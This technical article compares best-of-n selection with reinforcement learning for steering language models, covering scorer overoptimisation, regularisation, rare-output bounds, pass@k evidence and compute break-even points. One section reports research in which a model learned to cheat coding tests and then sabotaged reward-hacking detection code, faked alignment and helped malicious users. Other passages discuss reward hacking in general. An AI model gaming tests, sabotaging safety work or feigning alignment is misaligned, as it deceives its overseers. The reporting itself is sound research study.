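A developer who uses ordinary best-of-n has to stop increasing n near the point where true quality peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that true quality has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because it can't go up and down repeatedly, the best n is much easier to find.

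The reason is that a small increase in n makes texts above one particular quantile more common and all others less common. Taking the derivative of the logarithm of the quantile density $n u^{n-1}$ with respect to n gives 1/n + log u, which changes sign once, at $u = e^{-1/n}$. With 16 candidates, a further increase favours the top 6% of texts by score. With 64, it favours only the top 1.6%. If true quality is a function q(u) of the quantile, any turning point satisfies

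$$\mathbb{E}\left[q(u)\left(\tfrac{1}{n} + \log u\right)\right] = 0$$

where the average is over the winners of best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues use a sample of texts with both proxy and true scores to find the best setting, in an algorithm called HedgeTune. It also works for soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with higher scores favoured, and for a version of best-of-n that draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. Aminian and colleagues found that the randomness in soft best-of-n helps most when the scorer is poor.

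Schweisthal and colleagues also tested best-of-n on GSM8K, and their results show how much the right n depends on the scorer. They drew 512 answers to each of 1,319 problems from three small language models and scored them with two reward models, OASST (2023, 1.4 billion parameters) and the newer Skywork (1.7 billion). The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from one sample to best-of-256.

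| Language model | OASST | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With OASST, the average score of the chosen answers kept rising as n increased, while accuracy peaked and then fell. Qwen did best with only one candidate. OASST still helped the weakest of the three models, so a scorer that improves one model can harm a better one.

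The developer can't find the peak from the proxy score alone, so they need some true grades. Schweisthal and colleagues' method requires only one graded answer per prompt. It weights each graded answer by how much more common best-of-n would make it, which depends on the answer's percentile. For best-of-64, an answer at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 34, and one at the median gets a weight near zero. At n = 256, their 3,973 graded answers carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. Predicting the missing grades reduces the noise, but the estimates for large n remain uncertain.

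Picking the n with the highest estimate was therefore risky. With Qwen and OASST, it lowered accuracy in 73 of 100 trials, and the average loss over all trials was 0.8 points. A more cautious rule chooses an n above 1 only if a lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero. This rule reduced the harmful trials to 14 and the average loss to 0.2 points, but it also reduced the gain when the scorer was good. With Gemma and Skywork, it gained 20.6 points, 3.1 less than best-of-256.

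### Correcting the score

Another remedy is to change the score that selection or training uses. In regularised best-of-n, a method from Yuu Jinnai and colleagues, the simplest version adds the starting model's own log-probability to the score:

$$r(x,y) + c \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a strange reply scores 3 points more than a normal one, but its log-probability is 40 nats lower. With c at 0.1, the strange reply loses 4 points relative to the normal one and no longer wins. Long texts also have low log-probabilities, so the correction can favour short replies unless the developer averages the log-probability over tokens. Jinnai and colleagues' main version instead favours replies that are close to what the starting model usually writes.

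Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, show that adding this log-probability amounts to changing the temperature of the starting model. The corresponding target distribution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

In this formula, a larger β means stronger steering. An α above 1 gives the starting model more weight, and an α of zero removes its influence. Wang and colleagues set the two weights using 200 questions with known answers. In a test with multiple-choice science questions and an artificial scorer of adjustable accuracy, the best α was near zero when the scorer was very accurate and higher when it was mediocre. When the scorer was worse than guessing, the best β was negative, because the answer it scored highest was probably wrong.

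The formula can also be applied to several language models that score one another's answers. On GSM8K, the weighted combination raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 1B from 43.7% to 62.8%, while the highest-scoring ordinary best-of-n baseline reached 59.4%. The combination brought no benefit when the strongest model in the group wrote the candidates, scoring 84.3% compared with 84.5% for ordinary best-of-n.

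In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. If one reply scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, and another scores 2 from every model, the first has the higher average, 2.2 against 2. The second reply ranks higher by lowest score, 2 against −1. It also ranks higher by the third method with a multiplier of 0.5, because the disagreement between models reduces the first reply's score to 0.92.

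The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, except that the researchers flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate human disagreement. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the lowest-score and variance methods showed no overoptimisation in best-of-n up to 12,500 candidates. The final gold score was about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Taking the plain average of the scores still led to overoptimisation.

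The ensembles helped PPO too, but didn't fully prevent overoptimisation until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a strength of 0.01. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the final quality. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning finds errors that five reward models share, though PPO also moved much further from the starting model.

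An ensemble can only catch errors on which its members disagree. If the people who made the comparisons preferred long replies, all five reward models will probably prefer them too. Wang and colleagues derive a formula for the effect of correlated errors, which has the same form as the one for near-duplicate candidates. If the errors of five scorers have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the five are equivalent to only 1.7 independent scorers.

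Another remedy in reinforcement learning is to collect new comparisons as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Under Gao and colleagues' law, dividing a total distance d into k equal rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. This result assumes the constants stay the same in each round and the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

### A limit on rare outputs

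All these results concern average quality. For safety, the worst outputs may matter more, and here best-of-n has a guarantee that holds for any scorer. Let e be the probability that a sample from the starting model has some harmful property. The winner can only have that property if at least one of the n candidates does, so

$$P(\text{harmful winner}) \le 1 - (1-e)^n \le n\,e$$

If the starting model writes dangerous instructions once in a million replies, best-of-64 writes them at most 64 times in a million. This holds even if the scorer prefers dangerous instructions to everything else. If harms differ in severity, best-of-n can still multiply the expected harm by at most n.

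Jessica Taylor made a similar argument in *Quantilizers* (2016), a paper on limiting the damage from a badly specified goal. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as high, however harm is measured. Taylor also proved that, among all methods that guarantee this limit, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility.

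Rejection sampling with a minimum score that a fraction q of texts meet is a quantilizer. With q at 1/16, it can make any text at most 16 times as likely, the same limit as best-of-16, but it scores slightly higher. Its win rate is 97% instead of 94%, and for scores on a bell curve, the average rise is 1.97 standard deviations instead of 1.77.

A limit on average KL divergence protects much less than best-of-n sampling does against rare outputs that the scorer overrates. Best-of-60,000 has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the starting model, and it returns an output that the starting model produces once in a million samples at most 6% of the time. A trained model could produce the same output about 76% of the time and still be within 10 nats of the starting model.

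If scores lie between 0 and R, the exact optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning can make no text more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as common as it was in the original model. This limit is often very large. It is over three million when the scores span six standard deviations and β is 0.4, which matches the drift of best-of-64 on a bell curve. A real training run may also stop far from the optimum, and then the limit doesn't apply.

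### When a model learns the exploit

Best-of-n sampling may return an output that exploits the scorer's errors, but it doesn't change the model, so the next request starts from the same distribution. Reinforcement learning makes the behaviour that led to the exploit more likely in future, which can affect the model's behaviour on other tasks.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it appears to pass. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because such cheating worked on them. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated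 with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It cheated just as much, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The harm therefore depended partly on what cheating meant in context. The researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and picked vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows that such generalisation can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in normal training.

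Best-of-n with the same faulty tests would also have returned programs that cheat, but it would not have changed how the model treats malicious users or safety research.

### How much protection does the limit give?

The factor of n is reassuring only if n is small and the starting model very rarely produces the harmful output. With 60,000 candidates, an output that the starting model produces once in 10,000 samples could be the final output almost every time. Gao and colleagues used that many candidates only as a test. With 16 or 64, the limit is much tighter.

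A harmful starting model is a more serious problem. If a model already cheats on 10% of programming tasks, perhaps because of earlier reinforcement learning, and the scorer can't detect cheating, best-of-16 could return a cheating program 81% of the time. Running best-of-n on an RL fine-tuned model limits only the harm that selection adds. Taylor's guarantee is likewise only as good as the trusted distribution.

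The limit also weakens when a system selects many times within one task. If it writes 16 sentences and picks the best of 16 versions of each, it can make a particular complete text up to $16^{16}$ (about 18 quintillion) times as common. The same is true of an agent that chooses each action by best-of-n. To keep the original limit, the developer has to generate n complete attempts and choose among them, which is difficult when actions have effects that can't be undone.

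## Can reinforcement learning produce text that sampling would not find?

Best-of-n can only return a text that the starting model writes as one of its n candidates. If one sample in a million has the wanted property, a million candidates give a 63% chance of finding one, and a 90% chance requires 2.3 million. Best-of-n makes a text at most n times as common, and this limit applies equally to rare good texts and rare harmful ones.

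In reinforcement learning, each round samples from the model from the previous round. A text that was almost impossible at the start can become common after many small changes to the model, if the intermediate steps also score well.

### Ten choices in a row

Suppose a good text requires ten successive choices, and the starting model gets each one right with probability 0.2, independently of the others. It gets all ten right with probability $0.2^{10}$, or about once in 9.8 million samples. The scorer returns only the number of right choices.

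In a toy model, each choice has one adjustable number, the log-odds of getting it right. If p is the current probability of getting it right, a policy-gradient step of size 1 raises those log-odds by p(1 − p) on average.

| Updates | Each choice right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 in 9.8 million |
| 5 | 40% | 1 in 10,700 |
| 10 | 69% | 1 in 42 |
| 25 | 93% | 1 in 2 |

A batch of 256 texts is enough to estimate each update fairly well, so the whole run takes about 6,400 texts. Best-of-6,400 sampling from the starting model, with the same scorer, nearly always returns a text with seven or eight right choices.

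The partial credit is essential. If the scorer gives a point only when all ten choices are right, the chance that 6,400 samples from the starting model include a success is about 1 in 1,500. Without a success, every text scores zero, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change.

Selection can also use partial credit if the scorer can judge unfinished texts. Redrawing each choice until it is right takes five draws on average, so a text with ten choices takes an average of 50. Each new text takes another 50 draws on average, while the trained model gets half its texts right on the first attempt.

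### What pass@k measures

Researchers disagree about how often real training works like this. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming tasks that use an automatic check as the reward. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over a set of problems.

Pass@k equals the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect scorer. Good tests can come close to a perfect scorer for code. In mathematics, however, the scorer needs the known answer, which a user with a new problem doesn't have. Pass@256 shows whether a correct answer is among 256 samples, but a real reward model might still pick a wrong one.

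A model can score higher than another on pass@1 but lower on pass@k when k is large. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another has a 90% chance on half the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the second model solves 45% of the problems on average and the first solves 5%. The first model overtakes the second at 14 attempts, and at 100 attempts it solves 99% to the second model's 50%.

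### The starting models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their starting models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the starting models caught up or overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

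The researchers also followed one GRPO training run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The training problems came from the same collection as the Omni-MATH test.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
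| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the trained model scored about the same as the starting model when each had 256 attempts, and slightly higher on MATH500. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results. The trained model fell behind at many attempts only after longer training. Still, if training had made many near-impossible solutions common, the 256-attempt score should have risen at 150 steps, and it hardly changed.

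The lists of solved problems support this. Of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a starting model solved 23 at least once. After training, it solved 19, all among those 23. In a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

A model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the starting model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics questions that it rarely got right. For 24 of the questions, at least one solution used valid reasoning.

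One study concludes that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but does not add new ones. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions outperformed its starting model regardless of how many attempts both were allowed.

### How rare can a success be?

With a pass-or-fail reward, training can only reinforce successes that occur. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes training needs. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes fails by chance, and in a few games only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often the models saw a switch to the hammer before training them with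 GRPO.

In GRPO, a group of attempts at one problem has no effect if they all fail. Before training, the researchers calculated how many groups they expected to contain at least one attempt that switched and won. Across 400 runs, this number predicted well whether a model would learn to switch. The chance was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80.

When the models had seen the switch in at most one of 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training reduced the probability of the switch by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key. With four or eight times as much training, however, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned the switch.

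The threshold of 35 depends on the training recipe. If it held for a behaviour with a hit rate of one in a million, training would need about 35 million samples for an even chance of learning the behaviour, far more than best-of-n needs to find one example. A pass-or-fail reward is therefore a poor way to find something that rare. If training succeeds, though, the model can repeat the behaviour and use it on other prompts.

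In one reinforcement learning run, a model never tried switching tools on one type of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from other obstacles to change tools after repeated failures. Best-of-n treats each prompt separately, so success on one prompt can't help it with another.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports similar generalisation in Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every training puzzle that needed a solution of the form A/B+C, or a longer form built from it. The starting model could write such expressions but rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use the missing forms.

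### Runs that found new solutions

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested partial credit on a real language model. They adapted a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots, and invented a programming language for it so that the model couldn't have seen the solutions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

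Training with a pass-or-fail reward alone did not improve the model. When the researchers instead rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. After they switched to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

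This is close to the toy example, since partial credit made complete successes frequent enough to turn up in sampling, and the stricter reward then made them common. The starting model may still have been able to solve some puzzles, because zero successes in 12,800 samples is consistent with an average success rate of up to about one in 4,000. But best-of-128 would have failed on every puzzle, and the trained model solved nearly all of them.

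The trained models did less well on problems that needed an unconventional approach. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports that training on mathematics improved individual skills, but that accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

Longer training may also help. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, which trained a model for much longer than usual and reported progress on letter puzzles that the starting model did badly on. When such a run becomes unstable or stops improving, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets it by making the current model the new reference for the KL penalty and clearing the optimiser's memory of past updates. Each reset allows the model to move further from the starting model.

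A later comparison found little sign of new solutions in released models. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested 20 RL-trained models, including ProRL v2, against their starting models on physics and mathematics. All the starting models already wrote out long reasoning before answering. Each model made eight attempts per problem, and Yang divided the change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

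- finishing, or giving an answer before the token limit;
- reliability, or being right more often once finished;
- reach, or solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the reverse.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Even that figure is probably too high, because eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, so this test should have made new solutions look more common than they were. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as new solutions after resampling or a reading of the solutions. At the 8,000-token limit ProRL v2 trained with, its whole gain on physics came from finishing within that limit.

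These results are consistent if most published training runs use problems that the starting model already solves sometimes. Training can then reinforce those solutions, with little pressure to find others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that its own runs mostly strengthened existing behaviour. It treats that finding as specific to its recipes and notes that it didn't test training as long as ProRL's.

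### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely solutions likelier, sampling might achieve the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which aims at the starting model's own distribution raised to a power:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

If each solution's probability is raised to the power α = 4 and the results are rescaled to sum to 1, a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Researchers call this distribution sharpening. It uses only the language model's probabilities, without a reward model or answer check.

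Lowering the temperature also favours probable tokens, but it doesn't account for the text that follows them. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 40%, and another leads to two solutions with probability 30% each. At a temperature of 1/4, the model picks the first opening 16% of the time, because the second has a higher total probability, 60%. Power sampling with α = 4 picks the first opening 61% of the time, because that opening leads to the most probable complete solution.

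The algorithm resembles QAlign, but it accepts or rejects each rewritten text based on the model's own probabilities instead of a reward. Karan and Du compared it with GRPO training on mathematics. The table shows the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each score is the percentage of correct answers, except for AlpacaEval, where it is the percentage of wins against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
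|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the GRPO model had not been trained on. But sampling at a low temperature alone gave most of the improvement.

### Rewarding correctness instead of likelihood

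*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) made a more direct comparison by using the same reinforcement learning algorithm with two rewards. One was whether the final answer was correct. The other was the log-probability that the starting model gave to the text, which sharpened the model's distribution without any information about correctness. The table shows single-attempt accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three mathematics competitions.

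| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| Likelihood reward, best checkpoint | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Likelihood reward, end of training | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Correctness reward, end of training | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

Rewarding likelihood improved the model at first but later caused it to collapse. The cause is that each additional token can only lower the probability of a text, so the most probable texts tend to be short. A ten-token reply with an average token probability of 50% has a higher log-probability (−6.9) than a 200-token solution at 95% per token (−10.3). When the researchers made every response the same length during training, most of the collapse disappeared.

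On easier problems, sharpening sometimes worked as well as the correctness reward. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500, beam search scored 69.2%, compared with 66.9% after training for correctness.

The correctness reward also raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 45.6% to 66.7%. This is consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose starting models often needed far more than 16 attempts to match the trained ones. The experiment shows that information about correctness improves a model in ways that likelihood alone can't. But the improvement could still come entirely from selecting among solutions the model could already produce.

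### Less variety, less to gain from sampling

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's samples more alike, even when several solutions are correct. Suppose a model writes one correct solution 30% of the time, another 3% of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. Both correct solutions have the same advantage, but the common one appears in ten times as many samples, so training reinforces it ten times as much. In a toy model with one adjustable number per solution, a single step of size 1 takes the common solution from 10 times as likely as the other to 12 times.

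The trained model may lose the ability to solve other problems on which only the rarer method works. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses at high k to such problems, which the starting model solves only occasionally.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of variety on 120 AIME problems. Across 16 responses to each problem, a 4-billion-parameter starting model wrote an average of 15.6 different openings, and its GRPO-trained version wrote 3.2. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright".

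Another test used a hybrid of the two models. The starting model writes the text, but wherever the two models disagree about the most probable next token, the hybrid uses the trained model's choice. The models disagreed at about 4% of tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Attempts | Starting model | RL-trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
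| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

With one attempt, the trained model did as well as the starting model did with nearly four. At 64 attempts the ratio was about two to one, and at 256 the trained model had no advantage.

The hybrid kept nearly all of the trained model's accuracy at one attempt and beat it by six points at 256 attempts. It also wrote 9.7 different openings per 16 responses. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't require a loss of variety, though the hybrid has to run two models for every token. Raising the trained model's temperature doesn't have the same effect. Yue and colleagues raised it until the output was as unpredictable as the starting model's, and the trained model still solved fewer problems than the starting model when both had many attempts.

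In the same study, Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling did no better on these competition problems than always taking the most probable token. It improved results on the easier MATH500, but the gain was only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Together with Mittal and colleagues' results, this suggests that power sampling helps mainly when the model's most probable solutions are already good.

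### From correct answers to style and tone

None of these experiments measured pass@k for style or tone, and some of the conclusions carry over better than others.

A polite or cheerful reply is usually much easier to find than the solution to a competition problem, so it often doesn't matter that best-of-n can only choose from what the model samples. It does matter for combinations of several demands and for properties the starting model rarely produces, such as PPLM's topics, where ranking samples helped little. A reply can also be slightly more or less formal, and style scorers usually give a range of scores, which provides the partial credit that reinforcement learning needs to reach rare texts in steps. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment model, for example, moved further from its starting model than best-of-n can at any practical n.

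Reinforcement learning has been found to mostly change how often a model does things it can already do. This is also less of a limitation for controlling text, because a developer who wants a warmer tone, for example, seldom needs the model to learn something new.

Pass@k transfers poorly from code to tone, because no test can establish with certainty that a text has the right tone. A good text among hundreds of samples is therefore less useful than a correct program that passes its tests, because a style classifier may misclassify the text.

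Loss of variety probably does more harm in writing than in mathematics. A student doesn't mind if every correct solution begins with "Alright", but someone who asks for ten birthday messages wants ten different ones.

Power sampling scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval, the only test here of general requests. But the GRPO model was trained only on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show what reinforcement learning could do with a reward for style.

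## What does each method cost, and when does training pay for itself?

Best-of-n adds to the cost of every request, while reinforcement learning has a large upfront cost but adds almost nothing to the cost of each request. Training therefore becomes cheaper after enough requests, provided that one sample from the trained model is as good as the best of n samples from the starting model.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much compute a range of techniques use for training and for each answer. In one mathematics system, a language model writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one a verifier rates highest. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the compute used to train the language model, but each answer then took about 200 times as much compute as before. The paper also covered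 InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, partly by reinforcement learning on human preferences. This took about 0.31% of the original training compute and did not increase the compute needed for each answer.

### The costs of selection

If the language model and the scorer are the same size, best-of-16 takes about 32 times as much arithmetic as a single reply.

The scorer also occupies memory for as long as the service runs. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a scorer of the same size brings the total to 32 GB. Each candidate needs additional memory because a language model stores intermediate results for every token. For Llama 3 8B, these take about 0.13 MB per token, or 1 GB for 16 candidates of 500 tokens. Longer texts and a larger n can exhaust the memory. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues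 (2024) could complete at most 120 candidates at a time on an 80 GB GPU.

As n grows, waiting time rises less than the amount of computation. To write a token, the GPU has to load the model's weights from memory, and with only one text to extend, loading takes longer than calculating. If the GPU extends 16 texts together, it loads the weights once per step for all of them. The scorer is faster still because it can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. According to Sun and colleagues, waiting time hardly depends on n as long as there are enough GPUs.

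On a busy server, the waiting time can depend strongly on n. Jacobson and colleagues point out that more texts in progress can slow every step, and that some candidates have to queue when the server is full. The batch also finishes only when its longest candidate does. If lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, the longest of 16 candidates averages 677 tokens. The user sees nothing until the whole batch finishes, whereas a single reply can appear word by word.

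### The costs of training

Reinforcement learning needs much more memory, though only during training. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that PPO has to load the model it is training, a frozen copy of the starting model, and a network that predicts scores. Training with Adam, a common optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model that needs only 16 GB to run.

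Small models take little time to train. Rashid and colleagues used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, which took 106 minutes on one A100 GPU. Their 2.8-billion-parameter dialogue model took 29 minutes on four A100s.

These times cover only successful runs. A poor choice of step size or penalty strength can ruin a PPO run, so developers usually need several. A new objective or a change in the preferences behind the reward model also requires another run, whereas best-of-n needs only a new scorer. Both methods use the reward model, so its cost doesn't affect the comparison unless the developer collects new preference data during training.

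### A break-even example

The number of requests after which training has paid for itself is

$$R^* = \frac{\text{cost of training}}{\text{cost of best-of-}n \text{ per request} - \text{cost of one sample}}$$

Suppose that the language model and the scorer each have 8 billion parameters, that replies are 500 tokens long, and that prompts are short enough to ignore. Reading or writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on a token takes about six.

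Writing one reply then takes $2 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 500 = 8 \times 10^{12}$ operations, and scoring it takes the same number. Best-of-16 writes and scores 16 replies, which takes 32 times that amount, or $2.56 \times 10^{14}$ operations. The service would have to write one reply anyway, so selection adds about $2.5 \times 10^{14}$ operations per request.

For training, take a method such as GRPO, which needs no score-predicting network. Each training sample involves these steps:

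- generating the text, $8 \times 10^{12}$ operations;
- scoring it, $8 \times 10^{12}$;
- running the starting model on it for the KL penalty, $8 \times 10^{12}$;
- updating the weights, $2.4 \times 10^{13}$.

The total is $4.8 \times 10^{13}$ per sample, or $9.6 \times 10^{18}$ for 200,000 samples. Dividing by the extra compute that selection uses per request gives a break-even point of about 39,000 requests. A service with 1,000 requests a day reaches it in 39 days, and one with a million a day in less than an hour.

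When the scorer is as large as the language model, the size of the models and the length of the replies cancel out. With M training samples, the formula becomes

$$R^* = \frac{6M}{2n-1}$$

so the result would also be 39,000 for a 70-billion-parameter model with a scorer of the same size. The table keeps the 8-billion-parameter language model and varies the scorer and the number of candidates.

| Scorer | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 |
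|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 293,000 | 60,000 | 14,000 |
| 8 billion parameters | 171,000 | 39,000 | 9,400 |
| 70 billion parameters | 72,000 | 18,000 | 4,400 |

A larger scorer increases the compute both methods need, but it affects selection more, because scoring is a larger share of selection's compute. Training can also take much more compute than in the example. Adding PPO's score-predicting network, at the same size as the model, raises the break-even point for best-of-16 from 39,000 to about 65,000 requests. Doing ten training runs instead of one, or a single run with the two million samples that Ziegler and colleagues used, would raise it from 39,000 to about 390,000.

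The compute figures for InstructGPT give a similar order of magnitude. GPT-3, the model behind it, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which takes about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations by the same rule. InstructGPT's 0.31% of that is about $10^{21}$ operations. Compared with a selection method that multiplies the computation for each 500-token answer by 200, training would use less computation overall after about 28,000 answers. The two techniques served different tasks, so this comparison doesn't show which gives better answers.

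The n in the formula should be the number of candidates at which best-of-n matches the trained model. In WebGPT, the best of 64 answers was better than one answer from the PPO model, so a fair comparison would use a smaller n and have a later break-even point. In AlpacaFarm, even 1,024 candidates didn't match PPO in human ratings, so a break-even calculation makes little sense there.

The number of operations is also only a rough guide to price. Generating 16 candidates on a GPU that would otherwise be partly idle costs much less than 16 times as much as generating one, but on a full server the extra candidates displace other customers' requests.

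### Model size against number of samples

A developer can also spend extra compute on a larger model. Nakano and colleagues measured this trade-off for WebGPT in 2021, varying the size of the language model and reward model together. These were three of the combinations that gave the best score for their compute:

| Parameters | Candidates |
|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 |
| 13 billion | 16 |
| 175 billion | 64 |

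From one row to the next, the model grows 13-fold or 17-fold, while the number of candidates grows only fourfold. Nakano and colleagues concluded that it usually makes sense to use some compute on selection, but not too much. A small model with hundreds of candidates would have been a poor use of the same budget. These models are now very old, and the best proportions may be different for current ones.

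They found reinforcement learning useful mainly when compute per answer was limited. Doubling the number of parameters raised the score by roughly 0.09 points, where a one-point lead means an answer is preferred 73% of the time. The PPO model's 58% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.32 points. The trend is noisy, but it suggests that a model would have to be about 12 times as large to get the same improvement from size alone, and would use about 12 times as much compute per answer.

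### Abandoning weak candidates early

Ordinary best-of-n finishes every candidate, including those that start badly. Sun and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for help breaking into a bank account. One reply began with a refusal and another began to explain how hackers work. The reward model scored the refusal higher both on the openings (2.92 against −1.88) and on the complete replies (8.19 against −0.50), so the opening was enough to tell which was better.

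They then generated 1,000 replies to one prompt and scored each after 256 tokens. Stopping every reply that scored below the eventual best reply at that point would have saved 85.5% of the tokens and still produced the best reply. Nobody knows that cutoff in advance, so their method, speculative rejection, uses the GPU's memory to decide when to stop replies.

1. Start many more candidates than the GPU has memory to finish.
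2. When memory is nearly full, score all the unfinished texts.
3. Drop a fixed share of them, such as the lower half, and continue with the rest.
4. Repeat until the remaining candidates are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

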